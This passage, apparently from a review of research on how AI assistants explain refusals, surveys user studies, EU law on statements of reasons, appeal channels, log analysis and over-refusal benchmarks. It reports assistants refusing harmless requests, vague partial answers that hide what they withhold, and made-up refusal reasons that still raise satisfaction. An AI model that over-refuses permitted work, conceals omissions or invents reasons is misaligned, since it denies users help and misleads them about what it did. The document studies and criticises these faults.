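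They also found that the best predictor of satisfaction was how well a response matched the participant's expectations. This is less useful than it sounds, because the same person answered both questions about the same response, one soon after the other. Someone unhappy with an answer will probably also report that it wasn't what they expected.

The participants were playing roles, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they kept to them. They also didn't face the consequences of a refusal, as a real camper who went to bed cold would. The experiment used single questions with answers that GPT-4o had written in advance, so participants couldn't reword a question and try again.

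### Help that hides what it leaves out

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal. Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11. The increases in feeling disturbed were 1.58 and 0.26 points, respectively.

But in these answers the assistant never said it was withholding anything. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write responses that seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague, with no mention of refusing or limits. They call this an "illusion of compliance". A camper who asked about fire might read that friction can produce heat and that conditions matter, and conclude that this was all the assistant knew.

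The transparency ratings show how badly a survey can miss this. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, at 4.41 against 4.25. The difference is too small to mean much, but the explained refusal should have scored much higher, since it was the only one in which the assistant admitted to holding something back. Participants were rating how transparent the response *seemed* about what to disclose, so those who didn't know about the omission had no reason to rate partial compliance lower.

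In their published specifications, OpenAI and Anthropic both count undisclosed omissions of this kind as a fault. A developer that judged refusals by satisfaction alone would still choose them. Zheng and colleagues point out that people are often vague with each other to be polite, but the listener can usually tell. The survey didn't test whether users can tell when an assistant does this. The closest question was how far the chatbot had complied. Participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer, so they noticed that the answer was thinner, but they may have attributed this to a weak chatbot.

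One compromise is to give the general information and say what is missing, such as "I've left out the step-by-step method." No one in the experiment saw a safe completion with a stated reason like this. Satisfaction might fall, because people would learn that they hadn't received everything, or rise, as it did when an explanation accompanied a bare refusal.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often assistants use partial compliance without being told to. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on 45 neutral questions of their own and 440 questions that look harmful at first sight, taken from another test set. Each question had three versions, one with no motive, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. GPT-4o sorted the answers into the five types. The models adapted their answers to the motive, but they used partial compliance less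 than the other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models relied most on bare refusals, and Claude preferred redirection. All nine models are now old, so newer ones may respond differently.

One possible cause is the reward models that developers use in training, which score answers to teach the assistant which kinds to produce more often. Zheng and colleagues tested five of these, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked the bare refusal first when the motive was malicious. Two ranked a full answer first for the harmful-looking questions whatever the motive, so an assistant's refusal style could depend on which reward model its developer chose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. The low scores would be a good thing if they penalized concealment, but the scores alone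 don't show why an answer was rated low.

### When explanations stop helping

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether explanations still help when refusals become common. They showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions each, and each question came with a correct answer, a convincing false one or a refusal. They split participants into five groups of about 120. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups with the same number of refusals, one group saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer the question. The other also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

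When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but is unlikely to make up for frequent ones.

Another possible explanation is that participants tired of the repetition rather than the refusals. With two refusals, each participant saw each reason once, and with four, they saw each reason twice in the same words. A repeated reason starts to look like a template. Four refusals with four different, specific reasons might have done better.

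These refusals were due to missing knowledge, not safety. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" implies nothing bad about users and gives them no rule to dispute. The result is therefore only suggestive about safety refusals, such as those a biology student gets when harmless questions keep triggering a safety classifier. Still, it is a reason to doubt that better wording would make up for an assistant refusing too much.

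The reasons were also invented. Nahar and colleagues assigned them to questions as part of the experiment, and caution against reading them as reports of what happened inside a model. Participants were nevertheless more satisfied. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is true, and an operator could raise its satisfaction scores by adding a plausible but false reason to every refusal.

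Satisfaction also doesn't match the quality of answers. Participants rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones on average, but they still preferred a false answer to a refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on such preferences may learn to guess. Participants' overall opinion of the AI, however, was much the same in all five groups. An operator that asks customers only whether they like the product could therefore miss that they dislike its refusals.

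### Votes and behaviour

Some researchers have studied how people respond to real chatbots instead of collecting ratings in an experiment. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%.

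Pasch labelled refusals by their apparent motive, whether or not the assistant had stated it, so the results don't establish that people dislike being given ethical reasons. For example, the reply "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" to a question about hacking a computer counts as an ethical refusal. Some of the dislike may be due to the missing reason, and some to mistaken refusals, since an automatic moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of their votes, compared with 11% for flagged prompts.

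Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that the studies by Wester and colleagues, with about 105 participants, and by Zheng and colleagues recorded users' perceptions instead of their behaviour. *RAW* instead examines whether the user sends another message. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. In one example from the logs, two people asked the same model for the same violent gangster's speech. The person it refused left, and the other carried on. Kireyev compared many such cases across 15 models and two collections of real conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made another message less likely by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

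Whether a user sends another message after a refusal doesn't show whether they understood it. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. A user who understood the refusal might leave at once to look elsewhere, while someone baffled by it might try ten more times. To study understanding through conversation logs, a researcher would have to check whether the next message changed the part of the request that caused the refusal.

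It also matters when users rate a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. The survey was small and the ratings were predictions, but users may well rate a refusal more harshly seconds afterward than a week later. Tang and colleagues argue from the survey and 16 interviews that a refusal begins with what the user expected and continues with what the user does next, and that tests of a single message miss both.

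### What the studies leave out

None of these studies compares category-level reasons with element-level reasons. Dai and colleagues, summarizing earlier user studies, report that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives, but this does not show how precise the explanation should be.

Zheng and colleagues' explained refusals can't answer this question either. The sample explanation they gave GPT-4o was that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities", which is vaguer than a policy area. They asked the model not to copy the sample, so its explanations probably varied in precision, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this. Their questions, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", also had only one part, so there was no separate element for a reason to identify.

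In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, missing information and conflicting information worked equally well as reasons. Both reasons were stock phrases that would fit any question, so the experiment compared two kinds of reason at the same level of detail.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, also varied the kind of reason. Their chatbot refused ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as requests for story outlines, to encourage them to reflect on how much they relied on AI. It said that it lacked human abilities, argued that asking an AI was inappropriate, or suggested other activities, in tones from romantic to critical. One humorous refusal compared a request to "asking a toaster to DJ a wedding". The writers' reactions depended on the stage of their work, their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. But the chatbot objected to using AI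 help at all, so there was no particular part of a request that a writer could have changed.

Pasch's vote data provide the closest thing to a test of specificity. Among ethical refusals, win rate rose by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity to the prompt, and by 9 points for each standard deviation of length. Pasch calls both measures coarse. A refusal can resemble the prompt without identifying the problem, and a long refusal may be popular because it offers alternatives.

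Kireyev likewise found that, on one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals reduced further messages by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This comparison checked that both kinds discourage users from continuing. It doesn't show that length caused the difference, because the model may have written its longest refusals in reply to different sorts of request.

### A test of comprehension

The missing experiment would show people a refusal and ask which part of the request has to change before the assistant will help. The chemistry teacher's handout could be one of the requests. Each participant would read the list of twelve demonstrations and then one of four refusals: the template, "explosives", rule 12, or the name of the demonstration. Each should see only one design, because seeing an element-level reason would teach them what to look for in the next refusal.

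The restricted demonstration shouldn't always be the nitrogen triiodide, because many people would guess it from the description alone, and the template would look more informative than it is. The researchers could use invented rules and rotate the restriction among the three explosive demonstrations. A participant who always picked the most alarming item would then be right only a third of the time.

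A participant who guessed at random after reading the template would be right one time in twelve, or 8%. The word "explosives" should raise this to 33%, but only for participants who know which demonstrations are explosive, so the researchers should also ask about chemistry. Citing Rule 12 would also raise it to 33%, but only for participants who read the rule. The researchers should link to the rule and record who opens it, because the citation tells participants who don't read the rule no more than a category-level reason would.

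Nearly everyone who sees the element-level reason should pass the first question, because they can copy the answer from the refusal, which makes the question a little unfair to the other designs. A second question should test whether participants can predict what the assistant will do next. It could ask whether the assistant would accept the list if the teacher replaced the restricted demonstration with a homemade firework, or with slime. Someone who had read only "because of the nitrogen triiodide demonstration" might expect it to accept both, while someone who had read "explosives" should know that it will refuse the firework. If so, each design would do better on one question, and a message that gave both the category and the element might do well on both.

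The researchers should also ask about satisfaction, as a separate question, and about how sure participants are of their answers. A reason that leaves people confidently wrong is worse than a template that leaves them confused, because people who think they understand won't look for help. Testing several other requests, such as a job advertisement with one discriminatory condition or a newsletter that gives away a pupil's address, would show whether the results apply outside chemistry.

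Researchers could use two more groups to test whether users notice concealed omissions. Both groups would ask how to make fire without matches and get the same general answer, but only one would also get the sentence about the missing method. Both would then say whether they thought the assistant had left something out on purpose. If most people who didn't get that sentence said no, the high transparency ratings for partial compliance would be based on a mistaken belief that the assistant had withheld nothing.

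AI models are poor substitutes for human participants here, although using them would be quicker. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. A model may also have information about the policy behind the reason that an ordinary user lacks.

### How many people the test needs

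The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 50% of people answer correctly with one wording and 60% with another. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (called 80% power), the number needed for each wording is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation expected in yes-or-no answers, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference would therefore roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

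Testing four wordings would require 1,540 people before any correction for multiple comparisons. Four wordings can be compared in six pairs, and each added comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by six, which replaces 1.96 with about 2.64 and raises the requirement to about 594 people per wording, or 2,376 in total. Researchers who decided in advance to compare only the category-level and element-level reasons could skip the correction and would need 770 people.

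The gap on the first question could be much larger than ten points. If a third of people succeeded with "explosives" and nearly everyone with the name of the demonstration, a few dozen people per wording would be enough. The larger groups are needed where the difference is likely to be smaller, as between the category-level reason and the rule citation, or on the question about the firework and the slime. Groups of 120, as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, could reliably detect a difference between 50% and 68% but would often miss one between 50% and 60%.

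Asking each person about several requests would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than it seems, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If each person answered about four requests and the correlation between their answers was 0.3, the four answers would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The study would then need about 183 people per wording instead of 385.

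Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Nahar and colleagues paid each participant $2.94 for a session of about 17 minutes. At that rate, paying 2,376 people would cost roughly $7,000, before the recruitment company's fees.

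## Giving users something they can contest

A user who understands a refusal may still think it is wrong. To challenge it, the user needs a known rule to check the decision against, a statement of how the request broke that rule, and someone who can reverse the decision.

Suppose that the last item on the chemistry teacher's list had been a note on why nobody should make nitrogen triiodide in a classroom. Rule 12 restricts instructions for making explosives, so refusing the handout would be a mistake. How well the teacher could argue this depends on the wording of the refusal:

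| Refusal | Known rule | Stated finding | What the teacher can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform template | No | No | "Please look at this again." |
| Category-level reason | Only the area | No | "None of this is dangerous." |
| Rule citation | Yes | Only that something broke rule 12 | "I don't think a hydrogen balloon counts as an explosive." |
| Element-level reason | No | Yes | "That item is a safety note." |
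| Rule citation with the element | Yes | Yes | "Rule 12 covers instructions, and the last item is a warning." |

The teacher may defend the wrong demonstration if the refusal cites only the rule. If it identifies only the element, the teacher can describe the item correctly but won't know why the description matters. Leaving out the element matters less when a request has one part, since someone who asked for a song's lyrics and got a refusal citing the copyright rule can tell that the lyrics were the problem. A user who objects to the rule itself, rather than to how the assistant applied it, needs only the rule.

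A refusal can link to a reviewer, but whichever of these wordings it uses, the developer or operator has to employ someone to read what users submit.

### Removal notices on social media

Social media companies have explained their decisions to unhappy users for much longer than AI companies have. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds an independent Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions. In its *Nazi quote* decision (2021), the Board overturned the removal of a post containing a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels. It recommended that Facebook always tell users why it has enforced a rule against them, including which rule it was. It also asked Facebook to explain, with examples, what it meant by "praise" and "support" of dangerous organisations, because the name of a rule is little use to users if its main terms are undefined.

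A few months later, in *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* (2021), the Board went further. Facebook had removed a comment about the protests because the commenter called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board recommended that when one word or phrase in a longer post is an insult like this, Facebook should tell the user, who could then repost the rest. This amounts to an element-level reason, though the Board didn't use that term.

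The Board later reported that Meta had begun telling users worldwide which specific policy they had violated, for hate speech, dangerous organisations and bullying. Meta also began warning some users that a post might break a rule and letting them delete it and post again. Over 12 weeks in 2023, it sent such warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted the post more than 20% of the time. Some of those users may have had a good case for keeping their posts but decided that arguing wasn't worth the trouble.

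The best-known study of removal explanations is *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), in which Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. They compared what users did after removals with and without an explanation. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed, and the association was about as strong for explanations from bots as for those from people. The study was observational, so communities that explain removals may differ in other ways too.

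In a companion survey, *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. About 37% did not understand why moderators had removed their post, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation, or had read the community's rules, were more likely to think the removal was fair.

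Explanations may also affect people other than the recipient. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha examined 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities and found that users who saw explanations for the removal of other people's posts became more active than similar users who hadn't. An assistant's conversations are private, so other users don't see its refusals, but a developer could get some of the same effect by publishing examples of decided cases.

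Most of these results are about compliance or goodwill. A fall in later removals is good if the first removal was right, but if it was wrong, the fall might mean users had learned to avoid saying things the rules allow.

Letting people appeal doesn't necessarily make them see a system as fairer, either. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several forms of appeal in an online experiment. None improved participants' sense of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. Many of the written appeals disputed the use of automation or the aim of moderating content, as well as the decision itself. The experiment measured perceptions, so it isn't evidence that appeals fail to correct mistakes.

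### The EU's statement of reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turns much of this into a legal duty. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. When such a service restricts a user's content, payments, access or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a statement of reasons. According to Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, every statement must include:

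- the type of restriction
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, such as whether it followed a complaint
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and an explanation of why the content breaks it
- the ways to seek redress

Where relevant, the service must also state how long the restriction lasts, where it applies and whether it used automated tools. It names the person who complained only if strictly necessary. For instance, someone accused of infringing a trademark needs to know who claims to own it, but someone disputing whether a picture is sexually explicit doesn't need to know who reported it.

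The third item in the list requires both a rule citation and a finding, and the statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Suppose the teacher had published a handout containing a real recipe through a public link. An adequate statement might run: "We have disabled the public link to your handout in all countries until you edit it. An automated scan flagged the last item. Rule 12 bans instructions for making explosives, and this item gives quantities and steps for nitrogen triiodide. You can appeal here." This is only four sentences long, and Husovec notes that the article does not prevent a service from generating such statements automatically.

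The Act exempts services from giving a statement in three cases: when the content is high-volume deceptive commercial spam, when the service is carrying out certain official orders (which have their own rules on reasons), and when the service has no electronic contact details for the user.

The Act also requires all but the smallest online platforms (hosting services that spread users' content to the public) to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. A user can then go to an outside dispute body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but a platform that loses may have to reimburse the user's costs, which makes careless decisions a little more expensive.

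### Whether Article 17 covers a chatbot's refusal

An ordinary refusal to write something probably falls outside Article 17, although the question is not settled. The wording, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers restrictions imposed because "information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the terms. An assistant that declines to write a handout leaves the teacher's own words in place and withholds only text the model would have provided. Husovec also reads the list of restrictions as exhaustive. On that reading, a decision that isn't on the list doesn't require a statement, even if it counts as content moderation elsewhere in the Act.

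However, a lawyer could argue that a filter partially suspends the service when it blocks a prompt for breaking the usage policy. The prompt is information that the user provided, and the list includes suspending the service "in whole or in part". This argument seems weak for one blocked message, since the user can ask something else straight away. It is more plausible if the filter keeps blocking everything in a long conversation. Even then, the lawyer would have to show that the chat is a hosting service and that the company blocked the prompt for breaking its terms. The second point could be difficult to prove, because OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a notice of an extra check doesn't by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

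The European Commission's decision on ChatGPT doesn't resolve this. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class of service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer prompts. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

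Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists the duties that follow by January 2027. They are mainly risk assessments, independent audits, reporting and data access for researchers, and they concern the service as a whole rather than each refused request.

Treating search engines as hosting services would not help users much either. Husovec concludes that the search engine would then owe its statement of reasons to the website it had removed from the results. A newspaper might learn why ChatGPT no longer linked to its article, but the user who asked for the article would not.

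The companies' own reports support the same conclusion, though a company's view of its duties is not the law. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, and describes the model's training and prompt classifiers as protections that also apply to the rest. OpenAI lists ChatGPT itself among the services its report covers, but doesn't include refusals in its account of its moderation in 2024. The actions it lists are closing accounts, disabling shared links, blocking search results, restricting custom versions of ChatGPT and removing forum posts.

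Article 17 is therefore more useful as a model for explaining refusals than as a source of a right to an explanation. A user in the EU has a much stronger claim to a statement of reasons after losing an account or a public link than after a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that."

### Where users can take a dispute

The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction. Both companies let users appeal action taken against an account, but for a refused or blocked request they mostly offer a way to send feedback.

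| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A refused or blocked request | Thumbs-down button; Support if a harmless request is blocked repeatedly | Thumbs-down button or "Send feedback" |
| A warning | Appeal link in the email, or a form | Email to the company |
| A suspended or closed account | Appeal link in the email; a form for closures | Appeal form, after logging in |

For blocked requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI asks the user to send Support the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request's identification number and a short description of the task. These details would let an employee find the decision, but OpenAI doesn't promise to reverse it. OpenAI's general page, *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?*, gives two broad possible reasons, content violations and security measures, and suggests reading the usage policies. A user who followed this advice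 would have to search the whole policy without having been given a specific reason for the block.

The routes can also be hard to find. In the forum thread *Just trying to help report errors*, a programmer described getting a refusal with an instruction to report errors at OpenAI's help site, but finding no form there. Another user replied that errors could be reported through the support chat in the corner of the page.

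Anthropic invites users to report blocks that seem unrelated to the areas its classifiers cover, or that keep interrupting legitimate work, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. In June 2026, it also told programmers to use a "safeguard appeal form" for mistaken flags, according to a company message quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The message linked to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, which describes how to dispute bans, holds on organisations and warnings, but not blocked requests.

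Account appeals are more substantial. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits the company to reversing an action if the appeal succeeds, and in its 2024 report OpenAI wrote that a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives figures for the first half of 2026, which can be set beside those for the second half of 2024 in Anthropic's *Platform Security*:

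| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |

About one appeal in ten now succeeds, which is enough to justify the process. This doesn't mean that a tenth of all bans are mistakes, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Some overturned bans also date from before the period in which Anthropic counted bans. There are no comparable figures for refusals, because a thumbs-down doesn't lead to a decision to uphold or overturn the refusal.

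An appeal can also fail because the user was never given a finding to contest. In *Account Deactivated*, a ChatGPT user reports that OpenAI answered an appeal in July 2026 by upholding its decision "to issue a warning", although the account had been shut down, and said it would consider no further requests. The quoted reply contained neither a rule nor a finding, so the user could not tell whether the reviewer had looked at the right decision. One user's report can't show how common such replies are.

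### The argument for citing a rule

The case for rule citation can be set out in five premises:

1. A user can contest a refusal only by showing that it is wrong by some standard.
2. The developer has to have accepted that standard, or it can dismiss the complaint as a difference of opinion.
3. A published rule is a standard that the developer has accepted and the user can read.
4. The user can't argue from the rule without knowing which rule the refusal relied on.
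5. Somebody will compare the request with the rule and can reverse the decision.

If all five hold, a refusal that the user might want to contest should cite its rule. The first two are hard to dispute, except when the user wants a different rule. The third is close to OpenAI's case for publishing the Model Spec, which is that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature and lets them "point to text when behavior surprises them". The argument shows that a citation is necessary but not that it is enough, since the teacher who knows about rule 12 but not about the last item on the list is still stuck.

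Critics of premise 3 can object that published rules are often too vague to argue from. If a refusal cites a ban on "harmful" content, the user and the reviewer can disagree about whether the request was harmful, and the rule's wording won't settle the disagreement. OpenAI sets itself a useful standard, which is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. Users can argue from rules that meet this standard, and developers can improve the others by adding definitions and examples, as the Oversight Board suggested. A refusal is also easier to contest if it gives a finding the user can check against the request, such as "this is harmful because it gives quantities", rather than only "this is harmful". Some vagueness will remain, and in borderline cases the user is asking for the reviewer's judgement.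 The citation contributes less in those cases, but having a reviewer is still better than having none.

The objection to premise 4 is more serious, because the published rule may not be the one the classifier applies. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't cover the whole product or every internal policy. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions an internal version of its moderation tool, so a user can't reliably reproduce a decision with the public one. Dai and colleagues found that refusals changed without announcement. Anthropic calls some of its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 "intentionally broad". If one of these safeguards blocked a harmless virology question and cited the ban on developing weapons, a virologist could prove that the question had nothing to do with weapons and still not get the block lifted, because the classifier wasn't applying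 that ban.

The developer can meet this objection by publishing the classifier's rule and citing that instead. Anthropic has done the publishing, by listing the areas in which these two models hand requests to another model, including virology, toxicology and drug design. A refusal could say, "This model doesn't answer most questions about virology, including many harmless ones." The virologist would then know that proving good intentions won't help, and could use the other model or argue that the rule is too broad. A student whose question about a blood test set off the same classifier could reasonably complain, because Anthropic's changes in August were meant to let such questions through.

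Citing a rule gives users something to contest only if that rule played a part in the decision. If the software attaches a plausible rule afterwards, the reason is invented, and the user ends up disputing a rule that didn't cause the refusal. If the developer can't identify the rule, saying "an automatic check blocked this, and we can't tell you which rule it applied" is more useful than guessing.

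The last objection is to premise 5. Most users who disagree with a refusal will reply to it in the chat, which is not an appeal. The model that answers is usually the one that refused, it has no power over a separate classifier, and OpenAI tells its models generally not to debate how higher-ranking rules apply. Even if a user persuades the model, nobody has reviewed the refusal, so the next person with the same harmless request gets the same response. A persuasive person with a harmful request may also get an answer.

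A conversation can still settle some disputes. For example, if a security engineer replies that the client has authorised the work, the assistant can reconsider. It may not be able to verify this, which is one reason developers set up separate access for vetted users. When the user and the assistant agree on the facts but disagree about the rule, the dispute has to go to someone else. The assistant could prepare a report with the refusal, the cited rule and the user's objection for the user to check and send.

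A separate channel isn't necessarily staffed by a person, though. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the main contact point for users in the EU, alongside a telephone number, so a user could end up complaining about one chatbot to another. The channel still counts as an appeal if somebody behind it can change the outcome, even if a chatbot takes down the details.

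Appeals can also be too slow. A teacher who needs the handout tomorrow gains little from a reversal next week, and will probably delete a line and move on. After a single refusal, the useful remedy may be for the assistant to answer the next request correctly. An appeal is more useful when the refusal keeps recurring or the company has recorded it against the user's account.

Without a reviewer, premise 5 fails and so does the argument as stated. A citation would still help the user reword the request, and would let journalists and researchers compare the developer's conduct with its written rules. But a user who is told "this breaks rule 12" cannot use that information to contest the refusal if the company provides nowhere to reply.

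## Using reasons to find and correct over-refusal

A developer can use reasons to reduce mistaken refusals in two ways. It can sort past refusals by reason to find the groups with the most mistakes, or rewrite the reasons in the model's training examples.

### Finding mistakes in the logs

Suppose an assistant refused 10,000 requests last month, and 600 of those refusals were mistaken. An employee who reads 500 of the refusals at random will find about 30 mistakes.

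If the log gives a category for each refusal, the employee can find mistakes with less reading. Suppose 1,000 of the refusals have the category "violence" and 400 of those are mistakes. By reading 500 of them, the employee would find about 200 mistakes. If the log also tags the element that caused each refusal, it might show that the word "kill" caused 420 of the violence refusals. Suppose 380 of these are mistakes, such as refusals to explain how to kill weeds or a frozen computer program. The employee would then find about 90 mistakes by reading only 100 refusals.

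| Refusals the employee reads | Mistakes in the group | Number read | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all 10,000 | 600 | 500 | About 30 |
| The 1,000 in the category "violence" | 400 | 500 | About 200 |
| The 420 with the tag "kill" | 380 | 100 | About 90 |

The employee doesn't need to know in advance which group to read. The random sample would contain about 21 refusals tagged "kill", and about 19 of those would be mistakes. So about 19 of the 30 mistakes would share a tag, which is a strong hint about where to look next. An observant employee might notice the word without tags, but this would be harder if the cause were one line in a long document or the requests were in twenty languages.

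The category alone could also lead the developer to the wrong fix. Only 20 of the 580 violence refusals outside the "kill" group, about 3%, are mistakes. A developer who knew only that 40% of all violence refusals were mistaken might relax the rules for the whole category, and the model might then answer requests it should refuse. Even in the "kill" group, 40 refusals were correct, so the developer should check that the corrected model answers the 380 requests it wrongly refused and still refuses the other 40.

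The random sample is still needed to estimate the overall rate of mistakes. If the true rate is 6%, a sample of 500 refusals will usually give an estimate between 4% and 8%. The 90% rate in the "kill" group can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the log, and an employee who reads only that group will miss the other 220 mistakes.

Real models make mistakes in clusters like this. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On one set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, the older Llama-3-8B declined to write anything "discriminatory or offensive". An employee who saw only the category "discrimination" might think this refusal was correct, but a tag such as "mentions being Jewish"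 would make the mistake obvious.

Developers can keep these tags internal and show users something vaguer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) prints part of the reasoning of o1, an early reasoning model, about a request written in a simple code. The user wanted to pay for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace the payment. In its reasoning, which users didn't normally see, the model decoded the request and identified the wish to avoid the police as the problem. The reply was only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." A developer could similarly log an element-level reason and show the user a uniform template, so that any hazardous detail in the tag doesn't reach the user. The developer would still have to limit which employees can read the log.

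A tag can be wrong about why the model refused, just as any other stated reason can. Before changing the model, the developer should delete the tagged words from a sample of requests and check whether the refusals stop. Developers can use the same test to find which element caused a classifier to block a request, as with the blocks that interrupted harmless work on Claude Fable 5.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

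Logs record mistakes that have already affected users. To find mistakes before release, developers use over-refusal benchmarks, sets of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest contains questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and OKTest is similar. OR-Bench contains borderline requests, such as one for help with a website that features debatable content and free speech.

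The leading models now refuse very little in the older over-refusal benchmarks. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 5,914 harmless prompts in August 2026, most of them from over-refusal benchmarks. The older benchmarks left little room for improvement. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately, so this result describes the models, not the complete products.

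The open models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested on OR-Bench are older or smaller, and they varied far more:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, mistaken refusals and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to accept more harmful answers to get fewer mistaken refusals.

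Models that process sound still refuse too often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The models made poor use of the background in the recordings, and average over-refusal fell for every model when it also received a written description of that background.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define refusal differently. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, but *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% for the same model. Kim and Kim judged one model's XSTest replies using two sets of instructions. The model's compliance rate was 81% under the looser set and 71% under the stricter one, which counted disclaimers and evasive advice as refusals. Human judges put the rate at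 74%.

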